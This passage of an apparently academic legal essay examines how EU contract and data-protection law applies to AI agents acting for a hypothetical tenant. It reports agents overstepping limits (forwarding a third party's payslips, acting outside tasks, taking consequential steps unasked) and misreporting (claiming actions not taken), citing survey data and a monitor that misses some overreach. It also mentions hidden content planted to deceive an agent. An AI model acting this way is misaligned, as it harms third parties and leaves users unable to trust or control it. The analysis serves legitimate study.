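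Contract law offers the best reason for treating Ana as deceived. If someone lies to a human representative, German law goes by the representative's state of mind, and the person represented can cancel the contract. Otherwise people would lose protection whenever they acted through others. The same reasoning works if the agent is a tool, since the landlord then resembles someone who tampers with a letter before Ana sends her reply. In both cases he knowingly used false or hidden content to obtain her agreement.

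The principle should not extend to every influence on an agent. In Allouah and colleagues' experiment, sellers could gain sales by adapting descriptions to the buyer's model. If such a description is true and visible, nobody has deceived Ana, even if it exploits a weakness in her agent. That weakness is a reason for her provider to improve the product. The difficult cases will be true statements that would persuade no human and that a seller includes only because they work on a particular model.

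### May a platform shut the agent out?

An agent can serve its delegator only on websites that let it in. Amazon sued Perplexity because the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser could shop inside customers' Amazon accounts. In March 2026 Amazon won a preliminary injunction that kept the assistant out. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western United States, lifted the injunction on 4 August (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*).

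The decision depended on who "accesses" a computer under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law. The court held that the assistant is a tool and not a person, so the user accesses Amazon's site with its help. Comet runs on the user's machine. It sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to click, but those servers never contact Amazon's directly. Amazon argued that the assistant does far more than display pages, and that Perplexity itself had compared it to an efficient human shopper. Perplexity preferred to compare it to a browser that fills in an address at checkout, and the judges did not choose between the two comparisons.

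The appeals court thought that an injunction against Perplexity "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon called Perplexity's assistant "uniquely reckless" and asked the full court to reconsider. On 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case is back in the district court.

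The ruling does not establish a general right of access. Amazon can still set rules through its terms of service, and the outcome might differ for an agent that opens the website from its provider's own servers. The court also interpreted an American statute. In the EU, the Court of Justice held in Ryanair v PR Aviation (2015) that a website may use its terms to restrict what others do with its data, even where copyright and database law do not protect that data. A property portal could try to use its terms to exclude Ana's agent. The European Law Institute's *EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision-Making (ADM)*, an interim report of 2023, proposed a "no barrier" principle for digital assistants, but the principle is not binding. Article 26 of the Digital Fairness Act proposal places its duties on those who offer agents, not on the websites the agents visit.

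Pattison and colleagues hold that a user's right to use a website includes the right to send an agent. They would accept restrictions that address a concrete harm by the least restrictive means. They also want agents to identify whom they act for and platforms to disclose how they treat agents. Platforms now often block or slow agents in secret, and developers respond by disguising their agents as human visitors. Both sides spend money on this contest, and websites that want to admit honest agents find it harder to recognise them.

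Platforms have legitimate reasons for caution too. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, list extra server load, weaker signals for detecting fraud and the exposure of other people's data. They also mention that agents bypass advertising and rankings, which is more a commercial concern than a safety one, so blocking agents can protect a platform's business model as well as its customers.

Zhang and Xu's economic model compares three ways to decide which agents a platform admits. If platforms decide, users and developers invest too little in agents, since a platform can shut them out after the money is spent. If users decide, developers invest too little in safety, because some of the harm falls on others. Zhang and Xu favour the third, in which a platform must admit agents that meet verifiable standards, such as those for authorisation, revocability, data minimisation and audit, and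 may refuse the rest. Their simulations illustrate the argument but do not estimate the effect in any real market. Much would depend on who sets the standards, because demanding ones could exclude small developers as effectively as a platform's veto.

Certification would also have helped Ana's partner. A certified agent would have had to keep third parties' data within the scope of its task, so it would almost certainly have lost its certificate for sending the payslips to a stranger.

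### Is Ana bound by the lease?

If the agent is a tool, Ana is probably bound, because she chose to use it and its acceptance counts as hers, whatever she had in mind. She would struggle to show a legally recognised mistake, because the agent accepted exactly the text the landlord offered. UNCITRAL's rule on unexpected acts would help her only if the landlord knew or should have known that she did not expect the penalty. The penalty's unusual size might be enough to show this. The agent's acceptance of a thirty-page lease within two seconds might also be enough, if the landlord realised that no human had read it.

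If the agent is a representative, a court would first have to interpret the mandate. "Securing" a flat normally includes signing a lease, so Ana cannot plausibly say that she authorised only a search. But someone who asks a friend to secure a flat does not usually mean "on any terms". A court could find an implied limit to ordinary terms, which a heavy exit penalty exceeds. The payment cap does not help either side much, because it does not cover the terms of the lease.

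The landlord would answer that he relied on appearances. He received Ana's identity papers and a deposit of 1,200 euros from her account, and he had no notice of a limit. Where the law protects such reliance, he has a good case for the lease as a whole. His case for the penalty is weaker if he knew he was dealing with an AI agent and that tenants rarely accept such a clause.

The European Law Institute's rules would shift attention to the provider, which should have given Ana a chance to confirm or object, and Article 22 might prevent the acceptance from counting as hers. Under the Digital Fairness Act proposal, she would at least have had to choose a setting before the agent signed anything. If there was a commission from the landlord, she would have had to confirm in any case.

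The legal basis also affects whether Ana can keep the flat. If the agent had no authority, the whole lease may be invalid, and she would escape the penalty but lose the flat. She could approve the lease afterwards, and moving in might count as approval, at least if she knew about the clause by then. If she wants to stay, she does better to accept that the lease is hers and challenge only the penalty. The directive on unfair terms would allow this against a commercial landlord, and in some countries she would not need it. Section 555 of the German Civil Code, for example, voids any penalty that a residential tenant promises to the landlord, even if an AI agent accepted the lease.

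## Consent: what a person agrees to when handing over a task

Before her agent could look for a flat, Ana had to accept the provider's terms of service, connect her mailbox and type her request. She may also have ticked a box about personal data. European law separates these acts, though all of them are consent in everyday speech, because each has a different effect, and none of them covers her partner's payslips.

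### Four ways of saying yes

| What Ana does | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a mandate ("find and secure a flat") | Whether the agent's acts count as hers towards a landlord | Whether the provider may process the personal data involved |
| Accepts the provider's terms | Her contract with the provider | Uses of her data that the service does not need |
| Grants access to her mailbox or account | What the software is able to open | What it may do with the contents |
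| Consents to the processing of her personal data | Whether the provider has a legal ground for a stated purpose | Data about other people, and whether any contract binds her |

A provider can lawfully process much of Ana's data without her consent. Consent is one of six legal grounds listed in Article 6 of the GDPR. Another covers processing necessary for a contract with the person concerned, which probably includes searching Ana's mail for her own rental documents.

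A commercial provider will usually need explicit consent, in addition to the contract, to process what Article 9 calls special categories of data, such as data about health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. In Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt (2023), the Court of Justice held that if a company collects mixed data in bulk and cannot separate them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under Article 9. A mailbox that is several years old almost certainly contains a doctor's letter or a receipt for a political donation. A provider whose agent opens the whole mailbox will therefore very likely need Ana's explicit consent, even if it has no interest in her health.

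### The conditions, applied to an agent

Article 4(11) of the GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, made by a statement or a clear affirmative act. Under Article 7, the controller must be able to prove consent, keep the request for it separate from other matters, and make withdrawing it as easy as giving it. Article 5 of Convention 108+ sets the same four conditions and, like the GDPR, allows other legal grounds besides consent.

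A company that sends a newsletter knows what it will do with an address before asking for it. An agent works out its steps after Ana has agreed, so nobody can list them for her in advance. Her consent can still be valid, because the conditions for consent mainly concern the purposes of the processing and who is responsible for it, but some of these conditions are hard to meet.

Consent is free only if Ana can refuse without being unfairly disadvantaged. The provider may insist on reading her rental documents, since the agent needs them. But it must not make the service conditional on her letting it train AI models on her letters, at least if it offers no equivalent alternative. In Meta Platforms, the court said that users must be able to refuse data processing that is not necessary for the contract and still use the service, if necessary for an appropriate fee. A tight housing market may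 also push Ana into using an agent, but that pressure is a different matter because the provider did not create it.

For her consent to be informed, she must know at least who the controller is and what the data are for. She can picture "landlords whose flats match your search" without knowing their names, but the companies that score applicants for those landlords are harder to picture. An honest provider would also have to warn her that the agent might send documents she has forgotten she has. She would then know about the risk, but still not which disclosures she was agreeing to.

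Silence does not count as agreement. The Court of Justice held in Planet49 (2019) that a pre-ticked box was not valid consent to cookies, so a default setting that lets an agent share documents would not be valid consent either. Typing "find and secure a flat" is a clear affirmative act, but it does not mention health or religion, and explicit consent requires an express statement. If there is a dispute, the provider must prove what Ana agreed to. In Orange Romania (2020), a telecoms company could not prove consent with signed contracts alone, because its sales staff might have ticked the consent box.

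The right to withdraw consent is much less useful once an agent has acted. Ana can stop the provider from reading more mail, but withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful or retrieve a document that the agent found and sent to a landlord within two minutes.

### Is "handle my mail" specific enough?

The instruction "handle my mail" is probably valid as a mandate, since people give secretaries instructions at least as broad, but it fails as consent because it names an activity without specifying a purpose. In 2013 the EU's data protection authorities gave "marketing purposes" and "improving users' experience" as examples of purposes that are usually too vague, and "handle my mail" is no clearer.

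The requirement that consent be specific is meant to stop companies from stretching a purpose after they have the data. A user who freely chooses to say "do everything" has arguably not been misled in this way, but the provider designs the screen on which she says it and benefits if her instruction is broad. Recital 33 of the GDPR relaxes the requirement for scientific research, letting people consent to broad areas of research because researchers often can't state every purpose when they collect the data. The GDPR has no similar recital for commercial services, although commercial purposes can be just as hard to foresee.

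Narrower wording makes it clearer what a person has agreed to. "Use my mail to apply for flats" states a purpose, and it covers Ana's rental references and the landlords' replies, but not obviously a medical letter explaining a gap in her income. "Send my last three payslips to the landlords I have shortlisted" specifies the data, the purpose and the recipients, leaving almost nothing to interpret. Ana's actual request resembles the first, which is probably specific enough for her own ordinary data. The payslips in Ana's case raise a different problem because they are not hers.

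### Can an agent consent for its user?

The agent encounters dozens of cookie banners on the way to the listings. The ePrivacy Directive, an EU law on electronic communications, requires websites to get consent before storing or reading information on a user's device, unless this is strictly necessary for the service. The agent may click "accept all" to reach the listings quickly.

The GDPR requires an indication of Ana's own wishes but does not say that she must click in person. Recital 32 accepts that people can consent by choosing technical settings. If Ana has told her agent to allow audience measurement on two named property portals and refuse everything else, the agent passes on a choice she made. If it accepts all cookies because that is the fastest way to the listings, the click does not indicate her wishes. The agent does not need her authorisation to refuse, because a website may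 not track her without consent.

The rules on consent protect the person whose data are at stake, and a controller that wrongly believed it had consent still lacks it. A website might argue that her agent's click should bind Ana anyway, since in contract law an agent's acceptance can bind her to a clause she never thought about. But contract law does this partly to protect the other side, who relied on what they saw. The website must prove that Ana agreed to be tracked, and a click by her agent is poor proof. In practice it will probably track her anyway, and she is unlikely to find out.

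New terms of service can raise both questions at once. Suppose Ana's mail service changes its terms during the search, and the agent clicks "I agree" to keep its access. Whether she owes the new monthly fee depends on her mandate and on what the mail service could reasonably believe. If the terms also let the service use her messages for advertising, the click is not consent to that use, even if she owes the fee, because Article 7 requires a separate request for consent.

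### Signalling the choice by machine

A browser or operating system could also send Ana's choices to every website automatically. The Commission's proposal to amend the GDPR included this as Article 88b. According to *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix Google lobbied out* (Rijo, 2026), the article would require controllers to accept consent or refusal sent this way, with a six-month transition period and an exemption for news media. The Council removed it from its text in June 2026, after what *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* (Dachwitz, 2026) describes as intensive lobbying. Nineteen organisations, businesses and academics, including the European Consumer Organisation and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, asked the EU institutions on 10 September to put it back. They considered it the only simplification in the package that would benefit people.

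Signals of this kind already exist. Global Privacy Control, which is legally binding in several American jurisdictions, sends a single value meaning roughly "do not sell or share my data". Advanced Data Protection Control, which the Vienna University of Economics developed with civil society groups, also lets a user agree to particular purposes and particular controllers. Under EU law a general refusal is valid, but consent must be specific, so only the second kind of signal could carry valid consent. Rijo cites research from May 2026 which found that Global Privacy Control could reduce the number of consent banners but not eliminate them without a change in the law, because the ePrivacy rules apply to storage on a device whether or not anyone later sells the data.

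The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) confirms that the position contains no duty for browsers. The position would instead make websites wait four months after a refusal before asking again, and exempt some cookies from consent, such as those that limit how often a person sees an advertisement (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026). Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. Until a signal has legal force, an agent must answer each banner separately. It can do this without tiring, but it follows Ana's wishes only if she has told it what they are.

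### Where the household exemption stops

Article 2(2)(c) of the GDPR exempts a person's "purely personal or household activity", and Convention 108+ has a similar exemption. Without these exemptions, anyone who keeps an address book would have the duties of a controller.

The Court of Justice interprets the exemption narrowly. In Lindqvist (2003), a Swedish church volunteer put details about fellow parishioners on a website, including one woman's foot injury. The court held that this was not a household activity because anyone on the internet could read the page. In Ryneš (2014), a man whose windows had been broken installed a camera that also filmed the street and the house opposite. The court held that the exemption did not apply because the camera covered public space. In 2018, it held that the exemption did not cover notes that Jehovah's Witnesses took while preaching from door to door.

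Ana is probably still within the exemption, because she is looking for a home and her agent sent the payslips to only one landlord. That would change if the agent had uploaded them to a profile that any landlord on a portal could open. It would also change if she were a self-employed translator with clients' letters in the same mailbox, since processing those letters is part of her work. Many people use one mailbox for personal and work messages, and an agent that searches all of it does not separate the messages covered by the exemption from the rest.

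The exemption protects Ana but not the company behind her agent, because Recital 18 states that the GDPR applies to those who provide the means for household processing. Both landlords must also comply if letting flats is their business. The partner could use the GDPR against the company and the landlord who received the payslips. The partner could hardly use it against Ana, though national privacy law might help.

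### Who can agree to the use of the payslips?

Only the partner can consent to the use of the partner's data. Ana may read a payslip that her partner mailed to her and show it to a friend, but this does not make her the partner's representative. Her contract with the provider does not give a legal ground for using the partner's data either, because that ground requires a contract with the person the data are about, and the partner never signed one.

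This leaves "legitimate interests", the ground in Article 6(1)(f). It requires a lawful interest of the provider or someone else, processing that is necessary for that interest, and no overriding interest of the person affected. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, applied this ground to a similar situation in its 2020 guidelines on payment services. When a budgeting app accesses its user's bank account, it also obtains the names of people who paid the user, which the Board called "silent party data". The Board accepted that the app may process this data to serve its user, but generally not for other purposes.

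By analogy, the provider can probably open the partner's mail long enough to see whether it is relevant to the search. Forwarding the payslips is much harder to justify. Ana had an interest in a stronger application, and the landlord may have asked for the household's income, but the agent could have asked the partner first. Because asking would have been easier and less intrusive, the disclosure was not necessary.

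If the payslip shows church tax, the provider would need the partner's explicit consent, even with a good argument about necessity. In a 2022 case about the online publication of Lithuanian officials' declarations of interests, the Court of Justice held that Article 9 also covers data that reveal a sensitive fact indirectly. That article contains no exception for legitimate interests.

Taken literally, this reasoning might make every agent that reads mail unlawful, because almost every mailbox contains something sensitive about someone else. A provider could cite GC and Others (2019), in which the court held that Article 9 applies to search engines only after a person's request and within the limits of their responsibilities and capabilities. But a search engine points to pages that others have already published, whereas an agent that takes a payslip out of a private mailbox and sends it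 to a stranger makes the disclosure itself. The argument might protect the provider when its agent reads the mailbox, but is unlikely to when the agent forwards the document.

Article 14 of the GDPR also gives the partner a right to be informed. A controller that obtained personal data from someone else must inform the person concerned, at the latest when it first discloses the data to another recipient, unless this would take disproportionate effort. Contacting every sender in a mailbox might fall under that exception, but contacting one partner about one disclosure would not.

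Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) supervises many of the largest technology companies for the whole EU. In its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools and AI model training*, published on 4 December 2026, it warned that people who write to someone with an agent are likely to know nothing about the agent or what it may do with their data. Several companies had planned to train AI models on private messages that their agents or similar tools extracted, but they have committed not to after the DPC told them that such training does not comply with the GDPR. The statement is specific to training, and the authorities are still assessing whether an agent may read or forward a third party's documents.

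The Council's October position could affect the partner too. It restores an article, dropped in a June compromise, on processing personal data to develop and operate AI systems on the ground of legitimate interests. noyb's *AI: EU Member States approve "digital expropriation"* (2026), a statement by an Austrian campaign group, objects that this would generally place companies' interests above people's rights, even for people who were never customers. Cornelißen sees it more as writing down a ground that developers already rely on, though its use has been disputed. If the article keeps the balancing of interests, forwarding the payslips would still fail that test. If noyb is right that companies would win the balance almost by default, the partner would lose their best argument when no sensitive data are involved.

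### The Council of Europe's draft guidelines

The Council of Europe's *Draft Guidelines on Privacy and Data Protection in the context of LLM-based systems* (2026), in the version of 12 May, deal directly with agents. They come from the committee that oversees Convention 108, and explain how Convention 108+ applies to systems built on large language models (LLMs), from development to shutdown. They supplement the treaty without changing it, and build on an expert report written for the committee, *Privacy and Data Protection Risks in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Barberá and Popa-Fabre, 2025). Under the guidelines, an organisation identifies, assesses and mitigates risks, then monitors those that remain. The draft warns that carrying out an assessment does not make the processing lawful, and that an organisation should not begin the processing if no measure can reduce a risk enough.

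A later version, dated 26 August, has a separate section on agents. PPC Land (2026), a news site for the advertising industry, describes its main recommendations:

- The controller keeps an inventory of every model, tool, memory store and data flow in the system.
- Each agent gets only the credentials that its task requires, and the controller can revoke them without delay.
- Permission to read data is separate from permission to create, change, send or delete them.
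- The agent does not get "open-ended access to entire mailboxes, drives, contact lists, databases or accounts" where narrower access would do.
- Memory that lasts beyond a session is off by default, unless it serves a specified purpose and the controller has reduced the risk.

Before an act with significant or irreversible effects, the draft also calls for effective human review.

Of the recommendations, separating reading from sending is the most relevant to the payslips. With permission only to read, Ana's agent could have found them but not passed them on. Task-limited access might have kept it from opening them, but is harder to arrange. Mail services can restrict an agent to a folder, a sender or a date range, but these limits don't identify which documents are relevant to a rental application, so someone or something has to read the mail to sort it. A regulator could see from the inventory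 that the agent can send attachments from the mailbox to landlords, but the inventory would not by itself stop a disclosure.

The draft also holds that calling a system an agent does not change who the controller is. A provider could not escape its duties to the partner by saying that the agent chose the attachment. It also could not rely on the agent's written reasoning to explain the choice, because the draft does not consider that text a reliable record.

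The committee discussed the May version at its June plenary and asked delegations for comments by 25 June. The Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2026) of that meeting schedules guidelines on neuroscience for adoption in November, but plans only "further discussions" of the guidelines on language models. PPC Land reported in September that the agenda for the committee's Bureau, its steering body, included no commitment to an adoption date. No record of a decision by the November plenary seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so the August text is best treated as a draft. Even if adopted, it would not be binding, and the treaty it interprets is not yet in force.

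The Spanish data protection authority published a guide to agents in February 2026. According to PPC Land, it warns that uncontrolled access to mail accounts, customer databases and staff records could breach the GDPR's principle of data minimisation, because the agent may use far more data than the task requires. Both documents therefore oppose letting an agent open everything in case it proves useful. The Spanish guide has more practical force because the authority can already fine companies under the GDPR. The Council of Europe's draft could influence more countries, because states outside the EU have also joined Convention 108, and many of them have no comparable law on agents.

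### What people do with approval prompts

Providers often respond to the problem of unknown steps with approval prompts. Because each prompt concerns one particular act, prompts can make agreement specific and informed, but only if people read them.

Most of the evidence comes from programming. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 93% of permission prompts. This figure alone does not show carelessness, because users should approve most prompts if the agent mostly proposes sensible steps. It does not measure how often people approve a step they would have rejected had they read it.

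The changes over time are more informative. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run without approval prompts in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching for trouble instead of approving each action. This is plausible, but the data come from the company that sells the agent, and people who complete 750 sessions may have been more confident from the start. Programmers can also usually undo a bad change, whereas Ana cannot recall a document once it has been sent to a landlord.

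Older research on phones suggests that ordinary users read even less. For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and observed 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions an app requested during installation. Only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. One reason is that people who have approved many harmless requests get into the habit of approving them to continue, which researchers call approval fatigue.

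Even careful approval has limits if the agent then does something else. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 posts about AI agents from eight Reddit communities, dated January 2025 to June 2026. With the help of a language model they found 4,367 posts that described an agent departing from its user's expectations, and 6,623 separate failures in them. These are the ones most relevant to consent:

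| What the agent did | Reports | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 863 | 13.0% |
| Departed from the expected or agreed course | 763 | 11.5% |
| Reported actions it had not taken | 679 | 10.3% |
| Acted outside the task | 498 | 7.5% |
| Took a consequential step without asking | 276 | 4.2% |
| Exposed information beyond what the user had authorised | 163 | 2.5% |
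| Asked when it should have proceeded | 81 | 1.2% |

Users complained more than three times as often that an agent failed to ask a question as that it asked a needless one. This is some evidence against removing prompts altogether, but the shares of complaints do not measure how common the failures are. People post about what annoys or alarms them, most of the posts came from communities of programmers and enthusiasts, and the automatic classifier found only about two thirds of the failures that human readers identified in a check.

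To learn more about how often failures occur, Mittal and colleagues gave 73 experienced users short scenarios in July and August 2026. Each person assessed five of the 23 kinds of failure. Participants considered the most severe failures the hardest to notice. One of the 14 people who rated the exposure of information had experienced it. It may be rare, or it may usually happen where users do not look. The case of Ana's partner would fit the second explanation, since Ana has no reason to open the attachments of an application that the agent reports as sent. The participants were mostly software engineers and researchers, who are probably better than most tenants at noticing that something has gone wrong.

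### What other limits give up

Prompts are one way to keep an agent within what its user agreed to. Other limits apply before or between prompts, and each has a drawback.

| Limit | What it gives up | Would it have kept the payslips private? |
|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | Control over debts and data, which it does not cover | No |
| Expiry date for access | Continuity in a long search | No, if the agent sends them before the date |
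| Permission to read but not to send | Speed, because Ana must send each application herself | Yes, if she checks the attachments |
| Prompts only for irreversible acts | A chance to catch small errors before they add up | Only if the provider counts a disclosure as irreversible |
| A second AI model that screens each act | Certainty about what it lets through | Perhaps |
| A rule to ask people before sharing their documents | Time, and possibly a flat | Yes, if the agent recognises whose documents they are |

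An expiry date is still useful because people forget what they have connected. Ana will need the agent for a few weeks, but without a date it could read her mail for years. The date causes little inconvenience if the agent asks for an extension shortly before it, and the request would also give her a reason to look at what the agent has done.

Asking for consent only before irreversible acts makes prompts rarer and so more likely to get attention. But someone has to decide in advance which acts count as irreversible. Most people would include a payment or a signature. A disclosure is easy to overlook because it looks like any other email with an attachment, although it is harder to undo than many payments.

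Using a second model to screen an agent's actions avoids tiring the user. Anthropic introduced such a screen for Claude Code in 2026 and reported that it missed 17% of a small set of real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. This is better than no screening and may be better than a tired person would do. But users who rely on the screen no longer know which actions they have approved, so it can prevent harm without obtaining their consent.

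All of these limits except the last leave the decision with Ana or the provider. A prompt asking her "Send these payslips?" might well have worked, because she would probably have thought of her partner, but her "yes" would still not have been the partner's consent. The agent had the partner's address from the mail it was reading, and could have written to ask for permission before sending the application.

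## When a person may insist on dealing with a human being

An applicant rejected by a landlord's scoring system could object that nobody told her a machine would assess her application, demand that a person review it, or ask to speak to someone at the landlord's office. People often describe all three as a right to deal with a human being, but they have different legal sources, and a firm can satisfy one without satisfying the others. For example, a firm that discloses that its chatbot is a chatbot meets the disclosure rule even if no employee is ever available, and a clerk can review an application carefully without ever speaking to the applicant.

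| What the person wants | Main legal source | Who owes it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To know that they face a machine | AI Act, Article 50(1); Framework Convention, Article 15(2) | The system's provider; under the treaty, the state | The AI Act rule applies; the treaty is not in force |
| To have a person involved in a decision about them | GDPR, Article 22; Convention 108+, Article 9(1)(a) | The controller | The GDPR applies; Convention 108+ is not in force |
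| To speak to a person | A 2023 EU directive on financial services sold at a distance | Traders who sell such services to consumers | Applies since 19 June 2026 |

### Knowing that one faces a machine

Under Article 50(1) of the AI Act, providers must design AI systems intended to interact directly with people so that those people are clearly told, no later than the first interaction, that they are dealing with AI. Providers may omit the notice if this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person in the circumstances. Certain systems that the law permits for detecting and investigating crime are also exempt.

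Article 15(2) of the Framework Convention has the same aim but requires less. Each state must "seek to ensure", as appropriate for the context, that people interacting with an AI system know that it is not a human. A government that tried but achieved little could still argue that it had complied.

These rules do not help Ana with the refusal, because the scoring system processed her data without conversing with her. Article 26(11) of the AI Act fits her case better. It requires deployers of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III to tell people when such a system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them, but it does not apply until December 2027. Until then, she depends on the GDPR. According to Cutter's *Explain Yourself*, a controller that takes decisions covered by Article 22 must tell people so on its own initiative, and again if they ask.

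The landlord may well have put that notice on the application page, which only the agent read. The Council of Europe's *Draft Guidelines on Privacy and Data Protection* (2026) warn that people may be unable to tell whether, how and why someone has processed their data. Delegation makes this more likely, since an agent can receive a notice without passing it on. A provider could solve much of the problem by having its agent pass on every notice of an automated decision.

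### Must the agent tell the landlord what it is?

Ana's agent also writes to landlords, who may want to know who is writing. If the agent drafts a message that Ana reads and sends herself, the landlord is dealing with Ana, and Article 50(1) requires no notice. If the agent sends the message and answers the landlord's replies, the landlord is interacting directly with an AI system. The article protects the "natural persons concerned", including people who are not users of the system.

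Because the agent is meant to correspond with strangers, the provider could not convincingly argue that it intended the agent to interact only with Ana and that landlords just receive its output. Nannini and colleagues' table of common agents lists Article 50 among the rules for sales agents, which also write to people who never chose to use them. A single application that leads to no further exchange is a harder case, because receiving one email is barely an interaction. If the landlord's software reads and answers the mail, no natural person is involved until an employee takes over.

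Article 50(1) places the duty on the provider, so if Ana deletes a line saying that an AI agent wrote the message, the article does not make her put it back. She could still get into trouble under contract law if she answers a direct question falsely. The article also does not require the agent to say whom it represents or what its mandate allows, which would be more useful to a landlord deciding whether to rely on its acceptance than knowing that it is an AI.

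Disclosing the use of an agent can hurt some tenants, because a landlord might discard every application that an agent wrote, including one from the tenant who is losing his sight. But disclosure can also protect the delegator, since a landlord who knows he is dealing with software has a weaker claim to the exit penalty.

### Article 22 of the GDPR, element by element

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, meaning without real human involvement, if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A controller can make such a decision only under one of three exceptions, and safeguards then apply.

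In SCHUFA (C-634/21, 2023), the Court of Justice had to decide whether a credit score is itself a decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated how likely a loan applicant was to repay, and the lender refused the loan. When the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had reached the score, the agency explained its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy, and said that its customers made the decisions.

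The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when accepting or rejecting a customer. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the agency could say that it had decided nothing, and the lender could point to an employee who had signed the letter. The lender would also be unable to explain a score it had not calculated. The court therefore placed the duties on the agency as well. It also read Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle, so people are protected even if they have not objected.

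If the landlord bought Ana's score from an outside agency and nearly always follows such scores, the agency has itself taken a decision about her. If he runs purchased software on his own applicants' data, he makes the decision, and the seller may not be a controller. The judgment leaves open how strongly someone must rely on a score for the score to count as a decision. A landlord who also calls the previous landlord and meets the applicant probably does not rely on it strongly enough.

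A rejection that a system sends out by itself is clearly a **solely automated** decision. So is a result that an employee forwards without examining it, since otherwise a firm could avoid the article by having an employee send out every decision.

**Legal or similarly significant effect.** The refusal has no legal effect on Ana, because she had no right to the flat. Whether it affects her in a similarly significant way is open to argument. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, this depends on whether the decision can significantly affect a person's circumstances or choices, whether the effect lasts, and whether it excludes people. Cutter names recruitment, finance, healthcare and education as areas where the article is likely to apply, and housing matters at least as much as most of these. The landlord could reply that Ana lost one flat out of several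 hundred. That argument has some force if he owns one building, but very little if he owns a large share of the city's flats or if other landlords use the same score.

A solely automated decision is lawful if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. The authorities do not consider automation necessary if a less intrusive method would work as well. A landlord with two thousand applicants therefore has a better argument for automating than one with twenty, who can read the applications. Consent is doubtful in Ana's case because her agent ticked the box, so she did not give explicit consent herself, and because an applicant who cannot get a viewing without ticking it has little freedom to refuse.

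A controller that relies on contract or consent for an automated decision must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If it uses sensitive data, such as data about health, it also needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

Article 22 therefore does not guarantee that a human decides. Where an exception applies, the first decision may be automated, and a person looks at the case only if the applicant asks. Ana has a good claim that somebody should examine her application, but the landlord may have let the flat by the time anyone does.

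EU law gives borrowers a broader right to human intervention. Under the new Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, they can ask for it whenever a lender's credit check involves automated processing of personal data, even if an employee made the decision. Tenants have no equivalent right, although landlords may use much the same information to judge them.

### The different wording of Convention 108+

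Article 9(1)(a) of Convention 108+ gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that significantly affects them "without having his or her views taken into consideration". This wording allows such decisions if the person's views are considered.

This protects Ana more than the GDPR does in one respect. The Convention's only exception is for decisions authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, so a landlord could not avoid the duty with a consent box or by claiming that the contract required automation. But the article does not mention human intervention. If Ana explains a gap in her income, and a language model processes the explanation and raises her score, her views have arguably been taken into account, perhaps more carefully than an overworked clerk might have managed.

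Under the treaty's explanatory report, people should be able to put their arguments in a meaningful way, for example by showing that the data are wrong or that a profile does not fit them. This favours a human reader but does not clearly require one. When the parties agreed the text in 2018, few people expected software to be able to follow an argument in a letter. The GDPR explicitly requires human intervention "on the part of the controller", so a second AI model would not be enough.

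### The proposed change to Article 22

The Commission's GDPR proposal of November 2025 would rewrite the opening of Article 22, replacing the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of cases in which they are allowed. These would remain contract, legal authorisation and explicit consent. The main change is that a firm could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have taken the same decision.

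Supporters can point out that the meaning of "necessary" is uncertain. A human could take almost any decision given enough time, so under a strict reading the contract exception would almost never apply. Firms that must answer thousands of applications a day need to know whether they may automate these decisions. Applicants benefit from quick answers and could still ask for human intervention afterwards.

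Critics object that the exception would then cover too much. Every landlord must decide whom to accept before signing a lease. If that decision counts as necessary for the contract, regardless of whether a person could have made it, very little remains of the requirement. Applicants would be left mostly with a right to ask for a person later, which depends on their knowing that they have it. Critics also dislike losing the word "right", but that seems less serious, because a text allowing automated decisions "only" in listed cases still prohibits them in all others.

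The change would matter in Ana's case if the landlord had few applicants. He would struggle to justify full automation under the present text, which still governs her refusal, but would find it much easier under the new one.

### When the person's own agent makes the choice

When Ana's agent accepted a lease, it made a decision with far greater consequences than the landlord's refusal. It used her personal data, and no human took part. Read literally, Article 22 seems to cover this, because it does not say who must make the decision. However, its safeguards are duties of a controller, so they require someone to be the controller.

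Ana is probably outside the GDPR because of the household exemption, and it would make little sense to protect her from herself. That leaves the provider, and the case for holding it responsible starts from SCHUFA, where the court interpreted "decision" broadly to prevent a gap in protection. The provider's model selected one flat out of several hundred on grounds Ana never saw, and she had as little influence on that selection as on her score.

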